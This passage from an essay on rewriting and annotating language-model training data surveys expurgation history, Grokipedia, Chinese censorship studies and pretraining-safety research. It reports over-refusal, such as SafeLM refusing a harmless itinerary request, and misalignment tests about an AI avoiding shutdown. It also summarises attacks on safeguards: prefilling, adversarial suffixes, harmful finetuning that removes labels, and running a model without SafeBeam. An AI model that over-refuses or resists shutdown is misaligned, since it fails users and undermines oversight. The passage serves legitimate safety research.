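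Old wording is especially likely to be changed when the rewriter is also trying to remove offence. In 1920 the *Duluth Herald* ran the headline "Infuriated Mob Takes Three Negroes from Police Station". A rewriting model might well change "Negroes" to "Black men", which is how a considerate writer would describe the victims today, but the change would misquote the headline. A model trained on many headlines altered this way could give a wrong answer to a student who asked when American newspapers stopped using the older word.

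None of the studies of machine rewriting described earlier counted altered quotations, so it is unknown how often any of this happens. As with other errors, the risk is greatest for obscure material, such as a small-town mayor's remark that appears on only one page.

### Pairs, labels and identifiers

The most useful remedy is to release each rewrite together with its source. The changes to *Fahrenheit 451* are known in detail because editors and students at Indiana University compared copies by eye and with a Lindstrand comparator, a machine for finding differences between printings. They could not have found any of the changes if they had owned only the 1976 paperback. If a developer releases both versions of each text, anyone can compare them, and a program can do much of the work.

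For example, a program could search the source for every passage that a rewrite puts in quotation marks. If the words weren't there, the developer could discard the rewrite or restore the quotation. This check would take little computation and would catch the mayor's altered promise. It would also reject some harmless rewrites, such as a dialogue between invented characters, so a developer would need to treat dialogue separately.

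Developers can't always publish the source page, because it may be under copyright or contain the threats or private information that prompted the rewrite. They could instead publish an identifier, such as the page's web address and, since web pages change, the date of the copy they used. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text, would let a researcher confirm that a copy found later was the right one. Identifiers would help a lot with SafeWeb, because researchers could look for its sources in the public collection they came from.

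A label is simpler but less informative. Xerox's customers knew that somebody had edited the book, but they still needed the ordinary edition to find out what had changed. Labels also get lost, as the Bal-Hi name did when Ballantine reused the text. Labels on training text are at least as easy to lose, because developers copy, merge and trim one another's datasets. If the label is in a separate file, a developer can lose it by copying only the text.

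Putting the label inside the document is safer, and the trained model can learn from the label only if it is there. The document might begin with a note that a model had reworded a 1998 article by a named author. But a training program may split a long document into pieces, and then only the first would have the label. Sam and colleagues scattered their warning tag throughout harmful pages, and a developer could do the same with a tag for rewritten text. The researchers did not test that kind of tag, so it is unknown whether a model would learn to be more careful about quoting from tagged pages.

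### "The entire corpus of human knowledge"

In June 2025 Elon Musk wrote that a coming version of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". He said xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, he thought models trained on uncorrected text contained "far too much garbage". He also asked users of X, his social network, to send in "divisive facts" for the training, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true.

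Musk is right that web text contains many errors, and correcting them sounds like rewriting for quality. But the request for divisive facts suggests that politics would also influence what counted as an error. The Decoder expected the plan to push Grok towards its owner's opinions and pointed to earlier interventions. In February 2025, for example, an xAI employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said the change was unauthorized and reversed it.

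That incident involved the system prompt, the instructions that a finished model receives before each conversation. Users can sometimes get a model to reveal those instructions, and a company can change them back in minutes. A change to the training text would be much harder to find, and undoing it could require retraining the model.

The plan also depends on Grok being able to recognize errors. In Kochelka and colleagues' experiment, the models often couldn't tell true facts from altered ones. But the subjects were obscure, and a newer model with a search tool should do better.

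Deleting errors would damage the historical record even if Grok never made a mistake. The false inscription on one of the Duluth postcards, for example, is evidence of how people excused the lynching. A corrected corpus would need to keep the inscription and note that it is false. When summarizing the plan, Musk included adding missing information, but for errors he mentioned only deletion.

### Grokipedia

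It is unclear whether xAI ever retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus, but the company did have Grok rewrite an encyclopedia. Grokipedia opened on October 27, 2025 with about 885,000 machine-written articles, according to PPC Land. Musk considered Wikipedia too liberal. He said his programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete" (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

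The first large comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia, *What did Elon change?* (2025), found that many Grokipedia articles closely resembled Wikipedia's and that some contained identical text. Grokipedia's articles were generally longer, with more citations but looser standards for sources. Some cited conversations with Grok. Such a citation makes a claim appear to have outside support, when the same model may have produced both the claim and the evidence.

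The political changes seem smaller than you would expect from Musk's complaints about Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of 1,394 pairs of articles, summarizes earlier research in which both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framing, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. That average may hide larger changes in political and controversial articles, where, according to the same summary, Grokipedia departed further from Wikipedia and used more unreliable sources.

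Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined Grokipedia's articles about him. One confused him with another Bill Adair, who died in 2002, and so credited him with 19 years in minor league baseball. The second was about the right man and was labeled "fact-checked by Grok", but he found 32 errors in its 5,600 words, or one every 175 words. Only seven were details that Grok seemed to have invented.

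The baseball article, in which Grok attached true statements to the wrong person, shows why provenance matters as well as faithfulness. Each sentence about batting averages may have matched its source, so a check of key points could have passed them all.

Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him, but he thought it dwelt on trivial events and lacked any criticism of his work. He also thought Grok was good at finding details missing from Wikipedia. He checked only articles related to himself, so his error count may not be typical, though he could spot mistakes that an outside reviewer would have missed.

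Readers have little chance to see how Grok decides on edits to Grokipedia. Wikipedia keeps the full editing history of every article, along with pages where editors argue about changes. Grokipedia lets readers suggest corrections, but LSE Impact Blog (2025) points out that Grok appeared to accept or reject them by rules that users couldn't see. By early 2026, Grok was increasingly proposing changes as well as approving them, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

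In August 2026, Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson reported in Lawfare that Grokipedia had made essentially no decisions on suggested edits since late April, though in its first months it had typically decided in about three minutes. Readers were still submitting about 216 suggestions a week, and 13,002 were awaiting a decision. The Next Web's *Elon Musk's AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* adds that none of the site's six million articles had changed and that xAI had not mentioned the halt. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

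Researchers could discover all this because Grokipedia is public and Wikipedia's originals are still online for comparison. They could not do the same with a private training corpus. PPC Land notes that Grokipedia's text also appears in answers generated elsewhere, so its mistakes spread beyond its own pages.

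## What readers and models come to believe

Grok's edits and Ballantine's cuts changed what people could read, but it is harder to find out whether such changes alter what people believe, because a government that rewrites its schoolbooks is usually changing other things at the same time. Some of the best evidence about people comes from China, where provinces adopted new textbooks in different years. Researchers could therefore separate the books' effect from most other influences.

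### New politics textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, every Chinese province except Shanghai introduced a new high school curriculum. The government wanted it to shape pupils' political views, and the chair of the committee that rewrote the politics textbook called it "the spiritual material that the country provides for its students".

Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, compared the old and new politics books. The textbook writers added some sections, removed others and revised many more. The word "election" went from 2 uses to 120 and "democracy" from 11 to 282. "Market economy" fell from 208 to 67, even though the new books were about a fifth longer. The new books taught pupils about voting, but also that political participation without the Communist Party's leadership would become disorderly. A passage on economics blamed unregulated markets for waste,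 instability and widening income gaps.

Each province began with the pupils entering high school that year, while those a year ahead kept the old books until they graduated. Suppose one province switched in 2008 and another in 2010. In the first province, any difference between the pupils who entered in 2007 and in 2008 could come from the books or from something else that differed between the two years. In the second province, both groups used the old books, so the difference between them shows what would probably have happened anyway. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of the books' effect. Economists call this method difference in differences, and Cantoni and colleagues applied it to 29 provinces at once with an equation of this form:

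attitude = year effect + province effect + β × new books + individual differences

"New books" is 1 for students who used them and 0 for the rest, so β is the effect of the books.

In 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, some of whom had finished high school four years earlier. Most of the effects in the table are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the students' answers varied. An effect of 0.25 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

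| Outcome | Estimated effect of the new books |
|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 higher |
| Belief that China is democratic | 0.21 higher |
| Belief that officials are public-spirited and bribery is uncommon | 0.16 higher |
| Doubts about unrestricted democracy | 0.16 higher, borderline |
| Doubts about free markets | 8.7 percentage points more students |
| Feeling Chinese rather than a world citizen | No clear change |
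| Support for protecting the environment | 0.16 lower, but possibly chance |

The government had wanted all of these to rise. The result for the environment is a warning to anyone who rewrites text to teach values, because the new books included a section on "green" consumption that evidently did not persuade these students.

The researchers also estimated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who came to hold a view because of the text, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across their questions was 8%, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. Earlier researchers had estimated rates of 3–8% for the television channel Fox News. A larger effect is plausible for a textbook because pupils spend three years with it and take exams on it.

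### Did the students change their minds?

The whole pattern is unlikely to come from students repeating what they had learned for an exam or becoming more careful about what they said, though some may have hidden their views. Cantoni and colleagues asked for opinions in a private online survey, and many students gave critical answers. About 65% rated their trust in local government at 3 or below out of 5. The new books also had no effect on trust in banks, foreign investors and other non-government groups, so the students had not become more trusting in general.

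The size of the effects is less certain. Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates answered the survey. When the researchers later questioned 347 students who had not taken part, 8 of the 12 main estimates had the same sign as in the original survey. The estimate for doubts about unrestricted democracy changed sign, but it was very imprecise.

A more cautious calculation, which allows for similarities among students from the same province, also weakened the result for trust. It raised the p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the books had no effect, from 0.006 to 0.062. The researchers write that the method made no difference to their conclusions, but 0.062 is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The p-value for Chinese democracy stayed below the cutoff, at 0.030.

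That result is also ambiguous. Students who used the new books were 7.9 percentage points more likely to know that villagers elect their village heads, so some may have rated China as more democratic because they learned this fact. Others may have adopted the books' definition of democracy, which emphasizes participation under the Party's leadership. A student who adopted that definition could rate China higher without changing any belief about how its government works.

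### Free access to uncensored news

Altered texts should matter less if readers can easily find the full versions and choose to read them. Yuyu Chen and David Yang, who also worked on the textbook study, report in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) that giving students free access to the uncensored internet did not by itself lead them to read politically sensitive news.

Chen and Yang randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing to a control group or to groups that received 18 months of free access to a tool for reaching blocked websites. Nearly half of the students with free access never used it, and most of the others ignored the blocked news sites. Cost had probably not been the main obstacle, since Chen and Yang note that similar tools were available for between nothing and $25 a month.

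Over four months, the researchers also sent some students with the tool newsletters about foreign websites, then offered them small rewards in news quizzes. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, this encouragement raised their average time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. Many kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended.

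These few minutes a week were associated with substantial changes in students' views and plans. Stanford SCCEI reports that trust in the government was 21.3% lower among the newly exposed students than among those without access. The newly exposed students also knew more about censored events, expected slower economic growth and were more likely to plan to study abroad, but were no more likely to protest. In a 2018 draft of their paper, Chen and Yang combined all their measures into one ranking and estimated that access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

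News spread only modestly from these students to others. A student whose roommate read foreign news and knew about a censored event was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

The Beijing students may have known that the government blocked websites, but unlike the American library users who borrowed banned books, they had no particular title to look for.

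If a developer leaves the original page in the corpus and the training program uses it, a language model learns from it, whereas a person may never choose to read it. Surviving originals may therefore protect a model better than they protect a person, provided that the altered versions don't greatly outnumber them.

### Democracy in two Chinese encyclopedias

It is debatable whether a language model has beliefs, but researchers can measure which words it associates with each other, or how it answers questions. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) used technology that is now old to measure word associations. Their experiment is still useful because it shows how an ordinary test can miss a political slant.

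Yang and Roberts compared Chinese Wikipedia, which the Chinese government has blocked since 2015, with Baidu Baike, a commercial encyclopedia that was about 16 times larger. Baidu reviews every edit before publication, requires editors to register their real names, and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive subjects. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page about the June Fourth Movement, the 1989 Beijing protests that the army crushed, Baidu Baike returned an error.

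Another team had already trained word embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same program. A word embedding is a vector, like the embeddings that Shao and colleagues used to compare whole texts. Here each vector has 300 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

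Yang and Roberts chose groups of words for subjects such as democracy, along with lists of positive and negative words. They then calculated an association score for each word t in a group:

s(t) = average cosine between t and the positive words − average cosine between t and the negative words

A higher score means that the encyclopedia's text links the word more closely with good things. To compare the two encyclopedias, they used

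effect size = (average s in Baidu Baike − average s in Wikipedia) / standard deviation of s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that words about democracy in Wikipedia have an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with positive words and 0.20 with negative words, for a score of 0.10. In Baidu Baike, the averages are 0.22 and 0.27, for a score of −0.05. Subtracting the Wikipedia score from the Baidu Baike score gives −0.15. Dividing that by a standard deviation of 0.30 gives an effect size of −0.5, which researchers conventionally call medium.

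Yang and Roberts used two sets of positive and negative words. The first reflected themes of Chinese propaganda, with positive words for stability and prosperity and negative words for chaos and decline. The second was a general list of praise and criticism. The table gives most of their results, and negative numbers mean Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia.

| Subject | Propaganda words | General praise and criticism |
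|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |

The effects for the Communist Party are large and positive on both lists, but some other results depend on the list. Compared with Wikipedia, Baidu Baike's text links freedom more closely with chaos and decline, but no more closely with criticism in general. A researcher who used only the general list would have missed this difference. On the propaganda list, the figures for elections and surveillance are small enough to be due to chance.

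On the general list, Baidu Baike seems more favorable than Wikipedia to people the Party denounces, the opposite of what Yang and Roberts expected. This is probably because Baidu Baike contains so little about them. Although Wikipedia was far smaller, it had more pages linking to 12 of the 18 people. If a corpus hardly mentions a dissident, a program has little basis for associating that person with anything, good or bad.

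### Equal accuracy, different errors

Yang and Roberts then used the embeddings to build programs that classified news headlines as positive or negative. They trained every program on the same labelled headlines, varying only the embeddings, and tested it on thousands of other headlines about the politically sensitive subjects.

| Type of classifier | Accuracy with Baidu Baike | Accuracy with Wikipedia |
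|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| Support vector machine | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Small neural network | 82.8% | 81.6% |

A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked Baidu Baike every time, though by small margins. But the programs made different mistakes. Those using Baidu Baike rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than those using Wikipedia, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. For example, one headline said that Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers and the Naive Bayes program with Wikipedia's embeddings marked it positive, while the same program with Baidu Baike's embeddings marked it negative.

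Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the slant because it counts every mistake equally. A program can misjudge hopeful headlines about democracy more often, and gloomy ones about something else less often, and still get the same total. Here the totals were close even though every test headline contained one of the sensitive words. A general benchmark with only a few such headlines would be even less likely to reveal the slant. The benchmark average that Maini and colleagues published has the same weakness.

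The gap was smaller in the better programs. For headlines about freedom, it was −0.13 with Naive Bayes and −0.04 with the neural network, on the scale of the labels. For headlines about the Communist Party, the programs differed little despite the large effects in the embeddings, so a strong association between words doesn't always produce a large change in what a program does.

Yang and Roberts can't separate the effect of censorship from other differences between Baidu Baike and Wikipedia. The encyclopedias have different editors and cover different subjects, and censorship also influences who becomes an editor and what editors know. Nobody can observe an uncensored Baidu Baike, and Wikipedia is only the closest substitute.

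### State media in a modern model

Yang and Roberts returned to the subject with five colleagues in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They searched CulturaX, a public training corpus, for text from about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official study app. About 3.1 million of the corpus's Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

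Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread elsewhere, so a developer who blocked official web addresses to exclude state media would miss most of it.

To test what such text does, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining with one of three sets of documents:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted;
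- other articles from state-controlled media, similar in topic, year and length;
- ordinary Chinese web pages that did not match the state media.

They then trained every version to answer questions, using the same English examples, and asked each one in Chinese about Chinese politics. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a version without the extra pretraining, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o should have chosen the answer from the version with extra pretraining about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, it chose that version's answer almost 80% of the time.

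All three sets made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect came from training on Chinese text. The scripted articles had the strongest effect. In one published example, the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered that it is. The model trained on scripted news denied this and called China a democratic country with a "people's democracy", while the one trained on other state media described a hybrid system.

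Waight and colleagues point out that their models were trained on the state media at the end of pretraining, and models tend to retain recent text better. The effect might be smaller if a developer mixed the same articles throughout the corpus. The timing doesn't explain why scripted news had more effect than the other two sets, because all three came at the same point.

Commercial models have evidently trained on some text from state media. When given the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from that text, they completed 3% to almost 10% of them nearly word for word. Messing, one of the researchers, reports substantially higher rates for newer models.

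The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. In a comparison of 37 countries, models' answers in a country's own language were more favourable to its government where the press was less free.

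These patterns fit the idea that state media influences commercial models, but they don't prove it. People who write in Chinese may think better of China for reasons unrelated to the scripts, and the companies don't publish their training data. A favourable answer can also be accurate.

### Which designs test rewriting?

The studies differ in how well they establish a cause and in what happened to the text.

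| Study | Does it show cause and effect? | How the text differed |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks (Cantoni and colleagues) | Mostly, because provinces switched in different years | Writers added, cut and revised passages together |
| Internet access (Chen and Yang) | Yes, because of random assignment | Students could read extra news that the state had blocked |
| Encyclopedias (Yang and Roberts) | No | Omission, official sources and different editors |
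| Continued pretraining (Waight and colleagues) | Yes, for the models they trained | Researchers added state media |
| Questions in two languages (Waight and colleagues) | No | Unknown |

None of them compares documents with rewritten versions of the same documents. The textbook reform included a lot of rewriting, but all the changes arrived at once, so nobody can tell whether a revised passage had more influence than a new one. The Beijing experiment shows what happens when people read material that a censor had kept from them, but it didn't test a softened version of that material.

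The comparison of scripted news with other state media comes closest to isolating the effect of how articles present events. Both sets covered similar topics in the same years, so presentation probably explains the difference between the models. But the articles were not paired versions of the same stories, so a scripted article might differ in its facts as well as its wording. Propaganda that repeats stock phrases may also be easier for a model to learn than a varied set of classroom scripts.

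Maini and colleagues compared models trained on original web pages with models trained on safe pages and rewrites, which is close to the experiment needed to test the effects of rewriting. But they did not ask the models who carried out lynchings, or why, so it is still unknown whether pages like the Duluth dialogue change a model's answers to such questions.

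## What rewriting gains, and ways to keep the original

Maini and colleagues tested how their models responded to harmful requests, and the results are the best argument for rewriting. They did not test what the models knew about lynching.

One study compared two models with 1.7 billion parameters, one trained on ordinary web data and the other on safe pages, rewrites, refusal dialogues and moral lessons. Right after pretraining, the first gave harmful continuations for 44.1% of the test prompts and the second for 28.8%. Post-training on refusal examples then brought the attack success rate below 2% for both, so a developer who stopped there would have seen almost no difference.

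The difference between the models returned after benign finetuning on school mathematics. The ordinary model's rate rose from 1.6% to 38.8%, and the safer model's from 0.7% to 23.0%. Companies often finetune a model for an everyday task and don't expect this to make it more likely to help with a crime. Maini and colleagues call the safer model's increase marginal, which understates a rise to 23.0%, but its rate clearly rose less than the ordinary model's.

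### How much of the gain comes from rewriting?

To see which data helped, the researchers trained a series of models, adding one kind of data at a time. They measured all the rates below after benign finetuning.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original web pages | 38.8% | |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Safest pages and rewrites | 33.6% | −10.2 |
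| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| The same plus moral lessons | 23.0% or 20.0% | −2.1 or −5.1 |
| The same plus harm tags and SafeBeam | About 8% | About −15 or −12 |

The researchers give two figures for the moral lessons, 23.0% in their charts and 20.0% in their text. They say these lessons produced the largest gain, but by either figure the lessons made the smallest difference of any addition.

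The whole package lowered the rate by about 30 points compared with the original web pages. The model trained on safe pages and rewrites did 5.2 points better than the one trained on the original pages, which is about a sixth of that reduction. Rewriting accounts for a larger share when the baseline is filtering, at 10.2 of 35.5 points, or 29%. The first comparison matters to a developer deciding whether to leave the web pages alone, and the second to one who has already decided to remove the unsafe pages.

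A model also used harmful pages to write the refusal dialogues and moral lessons. If these count as rewriting, rewriting's share of the total rises to between 52% and 62%. But they keep so little of their sources that a developer could add them to a corpus without removing the source pages. Their benefit is therefore a much stronger reason to write refusals than to replace existing pages.

Harm tags and SafeBeam account for the rest, between 38% and 48% of the total, and they don't reword the text at all.

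These shares depend on the order in which Maini and colleagues added the ingredients. Refusals might have helped just as much if the researchers had added them directly to the original web pages, in which case the rewrites would have contributed less. Nobody trained a model on that mixture. Each mixture also has only one figure, so chance could explain some of the 5.2 points.

### Knowledge and helpfulness

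Safer training barely affected scores on general benchmarks. The average over nine tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%, with or without the rewrites, refusals and moral lessons.

The scores for TriviaQA, the test of factual recall, are less encouraging. Filtering lowered the score by only 0.6 points. The rewrites were meant to restore the information lost in filtering, but adding them lowered the score by another 1.6 points. These differences are small, though, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found the opposite with the same rewritten data.

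MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that includes history, can't show what rewriting took away, because all the models scored between 27% and 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The other tests cover elementary science, common sense and school mathematics. None of the nine tests requires a model to quote a speech exactly, attribute an opinion to the right critic, or explain who did what in a massacre. The abstract's claim of "no performance degradation" is fair only for the abilities that the researchers tested.

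Another possible drawback is over-refusal, when a model turns down a harmless request. Maini and colleagues tested for this with 300 requests that sound harmful but aren't, and found their model at least as helpful as the ordinary one. However, they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an outside study, found a larger problem when it compared the public version of the model, called SafeLM, with an ordinary model of the same size. On 300 everyday requests, SafeLM scored 88.7% for helpfulness and the ordinary model 93.7%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, SafeLM scored about 13% and the ordinary model about 28%.

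A user asked SafeLM for a Japan itinerary in Shakespearean style, without commas. The model refused on the grounds that this was not a "culturally appropriate or historically accurate" way to plan a trip.

Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the refusals they cite are hard to defend. The rewritten pages may not have caused them, though. SafeLM was also trained on refusal dialogues throughout pretraining, which are at least as likely a cause, and its post-training data differed from the ordinary model's. A judge model preferred SafeLM's answers to a set of reference answers 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary model, perhaps because SafeLM had trained on six times as much text.

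### Harm tags

An annotated edition prints the author's words and puts the editor's comments beside them. A reader who objects to a comment can ignore it and still read the original text. Developers can do something similar with a corpus, most simply by adding harm tags.

Maini and colleagues inserted the tag at random positions in every segment scored as unsafe, and never in safe text. Of the three densities they tried, the best was 5% of the length, or about one tag for every 20 tokens. When the finished model writes an answer, SafeBeam acts after every token. It discards the half of the candidate answers in which the tag is most likely to come next, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

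The tags worked better when they were in the pretraining text. About 8% of attacks then succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with about 30% when the researchers added the tags only in finetuning.

Tagging the caption of the Duluth postcard this way would preserve the place, the date and the sentence about souvenirs. But the tag is a crude annotation. Its position is random, so it could fall before the harmful words or in the middle of a copyright notice. It would also be the same on a page that celebrates a lynching and one that condemns it, if the scorers flag both.

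The protection also depends on SafeBeam, which needs more computing than ordinary generation because it works on several answers at once. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without SafeBeam.

### A label after every passage

Li and colleagues put their annotations in a fixed place. Their program divides a page into passages of up to about 100 words, which normally end where a sentence ends. A small classifier, Qwen3Guard, labels each passage either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as "Violent", and the program adds the label to the text. The researchers call these labels safety reflections.

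They also added labels to the example answers used in post-training, so the finished model labels the user's request before answering and then labels its own answer passage by passage. It stops after an unsafe label because the program put an end-of-document marker after every such label in the training data.

To find out when the labels mattered, the researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and attacked them in two ways. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In the other, a program searches for a string that makes the model comply when added to a request. The table shows how often the models complied.

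| Where the labels appeared | Prefilling | Added string, first test set | Added string, second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from post-training. Labels in pretraining didn't help against these attacks unless post-training also used them, but models with labels in both stages complied much less often than models with post-training labels alone. Labels in both stages also made the model better at recognizing harm. It caught 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% when labels appeared only in post-training, but raised slightly more false alarms.

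The labelled model did only slightly worse than the ordinary model on general ability, averaging 46.8% on six benchmarks against 47.6%. It scored 96.0% for helpfulness on the everyday requests. These benchmarks also don't test quotation or historical detail, though that omission matters less for a method that keeps every sentence.

Labels are vulnerable to finetuning. Li and colleagues took two measures to protect their labelled model when they deliberately trained it on harmful answers. They mixed about 30 of its earlier training examples into the harmful ones, and they started each answer with the marker that introduces a label. The model then complied with 7% of harmful requests, compared with more than 75% for both the ordinary model and SafeLM. Without either measure, the labelled model complied with 20.75% after benign finetuning and 79.5% after harmful finetuning. A company can take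 these measures if it keeps the model on its own servers, but people who can download a model don't have to preserve its labels.

Attack rates from different papers are hard to compare. On what appears to be the same set of prompts, Maini and colleagues measured a rate of 44.1% for an ordinary model straight after pretraining, while Li and colleagues measured 9.9%. They used different training data and may also have judged answers differently.

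The labels give little information as annotations. "Unsafe: Violent" doesn't specify what is wrong with a passage or whose violence it describes. The end-of-document marker could cause a subtler problem. It makes sense after instructions for a bomb, but a history of Duluth has to describe violence and then continue to the trials. If the classifier marked the description unsafe, the marker would appear in the middle of the story. The corpus would still contain all the words, but the model might learn to stop at the killing. Li and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

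The moral reflections that Minder and colleagues added to their corpus are more like an editor's notes. They are long enough to mention that a slur was common in 1885 or that an accusation was false. The model can also make more mistakes in a longer comment, but the source text is still there beside the comment.

### What models can infer from safe text

Li and colleagues also built an artificial world of invented drugs, some with dangerous effects, to test whether removing or rewriting harmful text is enough. Stating that drug B causes heart failure counts as acceptable because patients need to know about side effects, but telling someone who wants to cause heart failure to use drug B counts as harmful.

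The researchers trained very small models, with 135 million parameters, on different versions of this world. One version left out all the harmful instructions but kept the side effects. The model trained on it could still work out the instructions, because it had learned that drug B causes heart failure and, from harmless examples, how to go from an effect to a drug. Prefilling attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time, and 43.2% of harmful requests succeeded after benign finetuning.

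Rewriting the text to describe each harmful outcome as dangerous did worse than leaving the instructions out, probably because a warning about drug B still contains the drug's name. The two rates with rewriting were 43.0% and 62.0%.

Removing every mention of a dangerous effect stopped nearly all the attacks, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of that fall was inevitable, because some permitted questions were about dangerous side effects and the model's training text never mentioned any. That makes the result less surprising, but a doctor would still need answers to those questions.

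The model with safety labels had attack rates of 7.6% and 2.2%, and answered 75.0% of permitted questions correctly. Its training text also excluded the harmful instructions, so this result doesn't show that labels would be enough without filtering. Real harm seldom follows rules as neat as those in this world, and the rewriting here was much simpler than rewriting a classroom script.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

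A developer can also add new documents and leave the web pages as they are, with no comments added. Tice and colleagues did this in the experiment that cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. They included news stories, research papers and science fiction in which an AI system faced a temptation, such as a chance to avoid being shut down, and behaved well. Many explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

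The score is the share of questions on which a model chose the worse of two actions. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect confusion as much as a preference for the worse action. The researchers had written thousands of documents for each of the questions behind the 9% figure, which could have taught the model how to answer those particular questions. But the score also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions for which they had written no documents.

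Filtering was less effective. Removing most discussion of AI, which meant replacing over 9% of the pretraining text, lowered the first score only to 31%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the score to 51%.

After post-training, the models trained with the added documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven capability tests. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training, so some of this drop may be due to chance. A developer doesn't need to add the documents from the start. Adding them only in the last 1% of training before post-training gave a final misalignment score of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout.

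Tice and colleagues also tried something closer to expurgation. They had public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI. *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, gained a "happy and steadfast AI companion". These stories worked much less well than the documents written about AI's decisions, so a developer who used them widely would be adding a character to Twain's novel for very little benefit.

The method that did work targets conduct rather than knowledge of the world. A model may learn from these documents that an AI should accept being shut down, but they contain nothing about who killed the men in Duluth or whether Pap's professor was free, and they don't correct or explain racist web pages. Even the effect on conduct was fairly narrow. Scores on the main personality traits hardly changed, and models trained on the documents still came to behave badly in general after finetuning on a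 narrow set of harmful examples.

Added documents can also teach whichever values a developer prefers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a written specification of how the models should behave, before the usual training to behave well. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described.

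### Does keeping the text also keep the danger?

The main objection to annotation is that a model learns the harmful text along with the note. Instructions for making a nerve agent still work with a warning label attached. The labelled model's 79.5% after harmful finetuning shows how easily someone can remove such a restraint. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, resisted long retraining because they had never learned the biology. Tice and colleagues found filtering the weaker method for shaping conduct, but they still recommend it for some technical details, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

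This objection also applies to rewriting. A faithful rewrite of the nerve agent page would keep the recipe, just as the rewritten warnings in the artificial world kept the name of the drug. A rewrite that dropped the recipe would be safer, but it would protect people by leaving information out, which a filter can do more reliably and with less work.

The objection has much less force for most of the texts that editors have expurgated. Readers gain no dangerous ability from learning that crowds bought postcards of a lynching, or from reading Pap's speech. The worry is that a reader or a model will adopt the attitudes in these texts, which a comment can counter.

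The table compares the methods. Its last two columns give the most important cost and risk of each, and most have others.

| Method | What remains of the source | Cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
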